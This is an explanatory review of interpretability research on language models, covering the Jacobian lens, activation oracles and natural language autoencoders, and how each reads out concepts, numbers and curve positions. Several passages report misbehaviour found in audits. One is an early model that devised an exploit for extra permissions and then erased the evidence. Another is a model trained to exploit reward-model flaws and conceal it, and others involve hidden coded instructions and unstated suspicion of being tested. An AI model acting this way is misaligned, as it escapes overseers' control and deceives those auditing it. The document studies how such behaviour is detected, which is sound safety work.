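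Models can also change the contents of the J-space when instructed. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" became the top word in the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". This control did not extend to the rest of the activation. An instruction to imagine that some JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations, but it barely moved a probe for real Python code after the team had removed the probe's J-space part.

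To test reasoning, the researchers used 50 questions like the one about the spider. Swapping the unspoken middle step produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, with 90 questions, the J-space part of the middle step redirected 61% of the answers. The rest of it redirected 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the word directions fixed.

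### What carries on without it

The team gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the name of each passage's language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

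A broader test removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected.

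Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the surviving tasks automatic. They cannot yet predict which tasks these will be, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space. The finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. The experiments still show that a model can use the same fact in two ways, only one of which depends on the word direction.

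### How a coordinate looks through the lens

With one direction per token, the lens can show a position on a curve only as a word or a blend of words. Suppose the directions for the seven day names pointed exactly at the seven days of the ideal weekday ring. The point on the ring halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday would then be 0.555 times Tuesday plus 0.555 times Wednesday. An average of the two days, which might represent uncertainty about which day it is, would be 0.5 times each. Both blends contain the same words, so only the small difference in strength would distinguish a time between the two days from uncertainty about the day.

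The ranked list is even harder to interpret, because Tuesday and Thursday would score fairly high even if the activation were exactly at Wednesday. Neighbouring values in the list are therefore not evidence that the activation lies between them.

None of the experiments moves an activation along a known curve to see how the words change, but several involve quantities. When a model was told to count characters silently, the lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" nearby. The readings were often wrong. When a number topped the list in Opus 4.5, it matched the true width 14% to 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

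A second experiment returned to line breaks. The researchers showed the model eleven passages and gave it three tasks that all depend on the line width. They also moved the lens coordinates for every number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

| Task | Number words in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
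| State the count | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The answer was off by one, since an exact swap would have turned 46 into 66. The model had the width available in all three tasks, but number words appeared only when it had to state the width or work with it. If Sonnet 4.5 counts the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does, it uses a position on a curve to break lines and converts that position into number words when a question requires them. The experiment does not show how the conversion works.

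The team tried to redirect simple questions about countries, months, animals and small numbers, with 48 swaps in each category. At normal strength, 42 of the country swaps, some of the month swaps and none of the number swaps worked. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them doesn't line up with the directions for the number tokens.

As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 or 42 changed the final answer as predicted, while replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The first addition seems to take place outside the J-space and leave a named result inside it. This would be consistent with the circles and number cycles that researchers have found in open models, where the calculation uses angles and the answer is a word.

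The lens can reveal such cycles if one looks at the scores of all the numbers instead of the top few. The researchers applied it to the input weights of a learned feature that responds to sums ending in 95. From 0 to 999, high scores formed thin stripes at every number ending in 5 and a thicker stripe around 95 in each hundred. These are cycles of 10 and 100, which no single word in the list would have shown.

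One test did create intermediate states, by replacing a country's name in 40 sentences with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, using 16 pairs of countries. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other, and the J-space part switched more sharply than the rest. This resembles the steps between weekdays that Gupta and colleagues found. But no country is halfway between France and China, whereas a mixture of 40 and 42 might reasonably become 41.

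### What an average slope misses

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat the lens as a linear approximation to everything the later layers do, so it cannot represent curvature. If an output depended on the square of a coordinate that is equally often positive and negative, the average slope would be zero and the lens would miss the dependence. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the approximation error was largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. They also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average, and that using only the most influential 10 to 20% of positions made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts.

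Their theory identifies the lens with the best linear prediction of the output when activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, and adds a correction when they do not. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from bell-shaped, and analyse the average differently. For a direction v of length 1, the lens's response is

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the effect of a small push along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across texts (ρ_c). When effects are averaged over tokens, one that keeps its direction retains its full strength, while one that turns by 45 degrees at each token averages to zero over eight tokens.

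The team tested this on small models that had to track hidden states moving around rings, and the lens responded to changes in speed as the theory predicts. A running character count also changes with every token, so the lens might miss it if a model carried the count forward step by step, though that is an extrapolation from the toy task. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that undo a chosen rotation before averaging, which could make such states visible.

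### Replications on open models

Anthropic invited an outside review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but thinks the J-space is a rough approximation of it that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer points out, for example, that many models split "22" into two tokens, so they could have a direction for twenty-two that the lens cannot identify.

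The reviewer and two colleagues also repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps changed the model's reports in the right direction, but weakly. The multilingual tests succeeded, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related that changing the direction for one partly changes the direction for the other. Anthropic had addressed this worry by showing that swaps of the middle step take effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer.

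Other tests are narrower. *J-Space* reproduces the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, where "spiders" topped the list in layers 22 to 24 of 34. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports readable, steerable contents in two models that run the same layers repeatedly. But only explicit training at every repetition predicted whether such a model could put newly injected content into words.

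### Concepts that take several tokens

To answer a question about event horizons, Llama 3.1 8B has to represent a black hole, but the lens can show only "black". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" does not solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built two extensions. Their template lens covers about 12,700 common words. A model writes passages that lead up to each word, and the researchers average the activations just before the word would appear. Unlike the J-lens, the template lens reads long words about as well as short ones, but the researchers have to choose its vocabulary beforehand. The oracle lens uses a trained model to propose phrases, which makes it similar to the trained decoders that write whole sentences. On Haiku 4.5, its phrases explained 31% of the variance. This can't be compared with the earlier 10%, because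 the team first rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, present a method called Concept Lens that needs less computation. It takes likely first tokens from a lens, has the model complete them using the original prompt, and compares a representation of each completed phrase with the activation. On 2,400 questions and five open models, the right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with another token lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Adding the right phrase to the candidates raised the rate to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so much of the difficulty is thinking of the phrase to test. One could give such a method candidates like "forty-two characters", but its coverage of a curve would then depend on how finely someone had divided the curve.

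### Outside the J-space, but perhaps still reportable

The line-break experiment is the clearest reason not to equate the J-space with everything a model could say. No number word appeared in the lens while the model was only continuing the text, but when asked for the width, the model stated it correctly on nearly every trial. Information can therefore be absent from the J-space at one moment and enter it when a question requires it.

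The boundary also depends on the tokenizer. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the reviewer's team found single Chinese tokens in the lens that meant roughly "what does this mean". Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. A model without such a token might represent the same thing, but the lens would have no single token for it.

An unreadable list in an early layer might mean that nothing in the activation is ready to be put into words, but it could also result from the errors Yan and colleagues measured in those layers. Even in the middle layers, the word directions probably do not exactly match the format the model uses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the next layer amplified some SAE features more strongly than the word directions, which they take as a sign that the lens captures only part of the underlying structure.

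The experiments that held word directions fixed suggest that reports pass through something close to the J-space. But content that starts outside the J-space can still be reported if later layers translate it into words, as the model evidently does for the width of a line.

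## How decoders translate activations into text

The Jacobian lens ranks single tokens, but an activation decoder is a language model and can write whole sentences. The two main kinds are activation oracles, which learn to answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which learn to write a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

### Asking an oracle

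Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended an earlier method called LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of trainable weights added. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

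h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This makes the added vector as long as h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. Discarding the length lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, or differences between activations, without separate calibration. It matters little for a feature like the weekday ring. The ring occupies only a few of the activation's dimensions, so moving a point closer to the ring's centre still slightly changes the whole vector's direction.

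The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions that the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the third kind, the oracle received activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

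Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions that it was trained not to reveal. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. The oracle's training data included no activations from specially trained models.

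The oracle still missed the secret word about four times out of five. Because it was not trained to express doubt, it usually answers even when it has little evidence.

### A round trip through text

An oracle learns to answer questions from examples with known answers, but researchers rarely know everything an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead uses the activation itself to check a description of it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation, AR(z). Its copy of the model stops at the layer h came from and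 is followed by a learned linear map and shift.

Training minimises the average squared error over many activations and descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA does not receive the length either. They report the result as

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. For example, if the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

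The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer cannot, because its output consists of separate words, which cannot be adjusted by small amounts to reduce the error. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor tries each one, and training makes the more successful descriptions more likely. In simplified form, the reward is

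r = −‖h − AR(z)‖² − β · KL

The second term keeps the text readable. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had when reinforcement learning began, and β sets how strongly that change is penalized. Without this penalty, training could lead the two parts to use a code that people can't read.

The penalty only helps if the verbalizer writes readable text to begin with. An ordinary copy of the model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The team therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text leading up to each activation. Its prompt asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an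 FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as the FVE rose.

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of five tests of how much its descriptions revealed.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide a comparison for these figures in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Using the open model Qwen3-8B, they trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Much of the variation among activations therefore reflects the most recent words, and a description can score well largely by conveying those words.

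A reconstruction can have a high FVE even if it completely loses a distinction. If the weekday ring accounted for 2% of the variance, a reconstructor that always guessed the ring's centre would lose which day it was, but the FVE would fall by only 0.02.

### Hidden codes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If exact wording or order had carried a hidden message, these changes should have destroyed it. Condensing the text to a few sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but these rewrites also removed ordinary information, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code.

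The descriptions contain many false claims. For example, an NLA given activations from a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about themes, such as "Joseon dynasty historical records", were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

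The team therefore reads descriptions for recurring themes, which has led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

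This pattern of errors is discouraging for curved features, because an NLA is more likely to get a specific detail like "42 characters into the line" wrong than a theme like "the text has fixed-width lines."

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even an accurate reconstruction may come from a false description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can score well by identifying an activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The link to apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating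 the reader's social class would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

The weekday ring illustrates their point. If the verbalizer writes "Wednesday", the reconstructor can put the activation in the right place on the ring, because it began as a copy of the target model's own layers and already has a ring for the days. Writing that the days form a circle would not help, because that is true of every day. Training therefore does not reward the verbalizer for describing the shape. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs read out what an activation encodes at one point and currently give no insight into the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses.

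#### Editing the description

Some of their experiments do connect the words of a description to the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, the word the model would use to end the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two results:

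Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was high enough, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering could have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, even though the edit inserted no number for it to repeat. But the original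 behaviour of giving even numbers was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words select different activations and that those activations affect the answer. They point out that the steering, not the reconstruction score, established this, because a wrong word that selected the same activation would have scored just as well. The state could also be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and all three would respond to the steering in the same way.

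They propose using the same procedure as a routine check. Researchers would edit one clause of a description and mark the clause as unverified if the reconstruction stayed the same. If it changed, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaved as the clause predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend a similar approach, treating descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means.

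Some hypotheses are hard to confirm. NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 referred to testing more often during evaluations than in real use, and tended to do so less after researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect suspicions the model does not express. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that represents only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

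### Whose knowledge a decoder reports

A decoder is itself a language model, so it may answer correctly from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested Patchscopes and decoders trained with LatentQA, starting with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama 3.1 8B decoder answered 64% correctly from activations, and the same model also scored 64% when given only the original text. Tests like this cannot show that a decoder reveals anything about the target model beyond the text that model has read.

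The team then gave the target model facts that the decoder did not have. They invented people with a country of origin, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. In one version, the attributes suited the names, so an outsider could guess them. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the last, both names and attributes were made up. These are the results for country of origin:

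| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA decoder did well only when it could have guessed the answer from the name. When it received activations from the target model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

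Li and colleagues also trained the decoder on made-up people that the target model had never encountered. A faithful decoder should have been unable to answer questions about them, but the LatentQA decoder gave the assigned country 12% of the time and the assigned food 45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had no more than ten possible values, but the decoder could have learned the assigned values only from its own training.

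Oracles trained on more varied data do somewhat better. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the shuffled-facts test, oracle training raised accuracy on open models from about 5% to about 14%. Accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These oracles evidently read some knowledge from the activations, as they did with the secret words, though not reliably.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. An NLA has the advantage that it receives no question, so it can't use one to guess a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress this difference from oracles, and found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10%.

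An NLA can still draw on its own knowledge. In one audit, the target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fake documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had also been trained to exploit the flaws listed in the documents and to conceal this. Some NLA descriptions named the Oxford study, although it appeared nowhere in the data used to train the NLA. But the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited the model's knowledge of the fake study. It may have decoded the general theme from an activation and supplied the name from memory. The descriptions still helped the audit, because automated investigators with an NLA could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, but they are weaker evidence that the activation itself contained the name.

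### Why useful content can disappear

Descriptions do not always become more useful as the reconstructions improve. Bazzani and Mossing tracked both in 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, each with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and a small penalty for departing from the original writing style (β = 0.01). Every measure of usefulness improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, and the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts. But the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, and at showing when an author had written a passage. Two other measures stayed flat.

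The researchers suggest three reasons why a description may lack useful information:

- **The activation may not contain it.** One of the flat measures was whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer. This depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and an activation may hold little information about that.
- **Training may not reward it.** A description has limited space. If quoting the text reduces the error more than naming a mathematical method, the quotation can push the method out.
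- **The verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet.** Scores for secret words and injected concepts were still rising for most of the training, so better training might improve them further.

The lack of a reward is a particular concern for positions on a curve. If a difference of a few characters in a line's length barely changes the activation as a whole, the verbalizer gets little reward for mentioning it.

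Bazzani and Mossing found signs that quoting can come to dominate an NLA's output. A version that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens copied runs averaging 11.2 tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. So far this has not noticeably harmed its scores.

They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, with another model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Doing it only for 50 extra rounds at the end made the claims considerably more accurate but somewhat reduced the detection of injected concepts.

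How well a decoder works also depends on which layer it reads. When the researchers injected a concept at layer 12, the standard NLA detected it more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24, the layer it had been trained on. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once helped. Each NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared across the three Claude models read a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the network. Haiku 3.5 begins to form its character-count curve much earlier, and later layers may not represent it in the same form.

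### Decoders in safety work

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Each activation takes about 500 tokens of text to describe, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invention. It also made it harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one token. Averaging would probably blur a character count too, because the count changes at every token.

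Anthropic uses NLAs to audit its models despite these weaknesses. Bazzani and Mossing cite an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised an exploit to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team now focuses more on work that can improve safety soon and less on a full account of how models work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output, which makes methods that inspect activations directly more urgent. The team has also put significant effort into investigating unwanted behaviour by Claude, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

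## What decoders do with numbers and positions on a curve

A number is easier to check than a description like "a text about historical records", which can be roughly right. Numbers are also the closest thing to a position on a curve that researchers have asked decoders to report. The results so far are mostly poor, although in several tests the activation may not have contained the number.

### An oracle that kept answering 10

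*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3 32B had to answer arithmetic problems without writing out any steps. The researchers took activations from halfway through the network, before the model began its answer, and asked the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for this model what number it would give.

| Correct answer | Oracle, asked if the model is about to produce a number | Oracle, asked if the model is planning an answer |
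|---|---|---|
| −8369 | 10 | 12 |
| 909 | 10 | 12 |
| 2408 | 10 | 123456789 |
| 138 | 10 | – |

The oracle repeated itself in this way whether it received activations from the whole prompt or only from the markers that open the model's turn. The researchers think it might have a fixed bias towards certain wrong numbers while still ranking the right number high among its likely answers, but they did not test this rigorously.

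Such a bias is plausible, because *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports one in answers to yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle nearly always answered "No" and was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But its probability for "Yes" relative to "No" distinguished flattery from non-flattery well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

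The table also lists the correct answers, which may differ from what Qwen went on to write. A model can easily get nested arithmetic wrong when it has to answer at once, so −8369 may never have been in Qwen's activations. This does not explain why the oracle gave the same stock numbers for 1 + 1. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop version of the study, recommends also running oracles without any activations. If the oracle still answered "10", that would be its default answer rather than a misreading of the activations.

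### Improved oracles

Bauer and colleagues trained better oracles by using activations from five layers instead of one, more text written by the target model, and questions about reasoning that the model had not yet written down. The overall score on their benchmark, AObench, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

It is harder to say whether the new oracles are better with numbers. In AObench's number task, an oracle has to name the numbers in an equation using activations from that same equation. It can do this by recovering nearby text, which is what most of its training teaches, but predicting an answer not yet written is a different skill. The number task is also one of four tasks in a combined score for avoiding invented details. That score rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but the other three tasks could account for the rise.

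Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on narrow tasks, where they consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. If this holds for curves, a researcher who already knows that a model counts characters would gain little from asking an oracle for the count, since a probe would work as well. An oracle would be more useful for suggesting that the model is counting at all.

Repeated sampling helps filter out some errors. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained and 94.3% of those were right. This filter would not catch a fixed bias, because an oracle that always answers "10" would give the same answer in all ten samples.

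### The confidence an oracle writes down

An oracle's confidence varies by degree, so researchers can ask for it as a number. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) had four oracles guess secret words and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100, using 20 words and 6,000 trials per oracle. They also had the oracles choose among five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and recorded the probability of "very high" rather than the label chosen. The two AUROC columns show how well each measure of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

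| Oracle for | Right answers in free text | AUROC of the written number | AUROC of the label probability | Right answers when scoring all 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.78 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.81 | 55% |

The written confidence numbers didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. The probabilities of the confidence labels were informative, even though the most likely label was nearly always "very high". Martorell found a milder version of this in mood ratings, where the probabilities contained more of the graded signal than the printed digit did.

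As the last column shows, an oracle was right much more often when it had to score the 20 candidate words than when it wrote freely. Most of its wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", and in a third to a half of those cases the scoring picked out the right word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly reports that an oracle can give the right word a fair probability without ever writing it. Researchers could test the suspected bias towards 10 in the same way, by giving the oracle a list of candidate numbers and checking whether the right one scored higher when it was the model's actual answer than when it was not. Torrielli and colleagues tested only words, and all four of their oracles follow the same training recipe.

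### Values inside a maths problem

In June 2026, researchers tested the NLAs released for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition maths problems. They made each model answer immediately, and the verbalizer then described the activation at the last position before the answer. Most problems were too hard to solve this way, so they focused on the 123 easiest, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45.

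The model's output often appeared in the description, but usually among other numbers, so a reader could rarely tell which one the model would give. Some descriptions also contained plausible intermediate values. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description from Gemma's NLA included the formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. For the number of diagonals of an octagon, it included the general formula and the answer 20 but no intermediate step. Descriptions seldom showed a coherent path from the problem to the output. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers across the full set, and only two descriptions made it reasonably clear what had gone wrong.

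The NLA could also be reconstructing the problem from the activation and then inventing the steps. An oracle for Qwen3 8B showed that this can happen. Given activations from the problem's own text, it wrote out a solution even when the model had got the answer completely wrong.

#### Changing one number

The researchers also changed only a key number in the problem statement and checked whether the NLA's reconstruction changed to match. For Qwen, the reconstruction hardly changed. It could distinguish different problems to some extent, but not versions of one problem with different numbers.

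Qwen's reconstructions were generally poor. Among the 39 easier problems that the model solved, only 10 reconstructions were closer to the real activation than the average activation over all the problems. Much of this error was an offset shared by all the reconstructions. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three quarters of the reconstructions beat the average. But the offset cannot explain the missing number, because it moves every version of a problem by the same amount and leaves the differences between versions unchanged.

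#### An answer that may not exist yet

These NLAs read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and the model may not have computed its answer by then. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the first token of Gemma's output. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80% of the time. At the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, so the answer could be present there in a form they missed. Still, even a perfect description of that layer might leave out the final number.

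According to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), even when a number appears in the text, linear probes can read its value accurately only after several layers, and probes that classify numbers need later layers still. A decoder test should therefore include a probe at the same layer. If the probe finds the number and the decoder does not, the number was present at that layer and the decoder failed to report it.

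Correcting a model's answer by editing a description is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose 65 descriptions with an apparent mistake, such as an irrelevant mention of the golden ratio. They replaced the mistake and steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This corrected 11 answers, but steering with the vector from another problem chosen at random corrected 10, so the content of the edit made little difference.

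### Rewarding names and numbers

If decoders lose numbers because nothing in training protects those numbers, researchers could reward decoders for keeping them. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to rebuild a short text from the activation at the text's last token. The decoder then wrote eight versions of each text, and further training taught it to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

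One of the scores, anchor F1, compares the names and numbers in the rebuilt text with those in the original and penalises both missing and invented ones. If the original contains 54 and 2002 and the decoder writes 54 and 1998, it reproduces half of the original numbers and half of the numbers it writes are correct, so the score is 0.5.

Rewarding the decoder only for anchor F1, which scores details, raised that score from 0.232 to 0.242. Rewarding it only for the gist raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.363 but lowered anchor F1 to 0.201. The decoder learned to convey the gist much more readily than the details. Part of the reason may be that training with rewards can only strengthen what the decoder already gets right some of the time. The activation at the last token may also hold little information about a number from much earlier in the text.

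A test on 250 one-sentence patient summaries comes closer to measuring a position, because age has a natural order. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within two years of the patient's age. Before the preference training, their decoder for Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of the ages right. After four rounds it got 27%, although names and numbers made up 30% of the reward. A model that saw no summary got 20%. They point out that the rewards rarely concerned a patient's age or sex.

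The training did clearly reduce invented names, which mislead a reader more than missing ones. Decoders that answer questions directly made up a patient's name in 87 to 99% of cases, while the new decoder did so in only 10%. However, it recovered the right name in only 3% of cases.

### Adding and subtracting activations

NLAs do better with relations between named concepts. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built on a familiar finding about word embeddings, that king − man + woman lands near queen. They did the same arithmetic with activations from four open models:

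h = h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

They then gave the result to each model's verbalizer. Across 30,176 such combinations, drawn from categories like capitals, currencies and past tenses, the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

The verbalizer might have described only "woman" and then named a related word, so the researchers excluded the cases in which the activation for the third word alone had ever produced the target. In the remaining cases, the combined vector still produced the target 77 to 82% of the time when the activations came from the word itself. With activations from later tokens, the result held up under this check only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

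The direction of a difference can thus be preserved in words, at least when the result has a name. These tests do not show whether its size is preserved, because the verbalizer receives every vector at the same length and the scoring checks only whether the fourth word is present, with no credit for a close answer.

This arithmetic also assumes that the same relation always points in the same direction, which is false on a circle. On the ideal weekday ring, Monday is to Tuesday as Wednesday is to Thursday, but

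Tuesday + Wednesday − Monday = (−0.60, 1.76)

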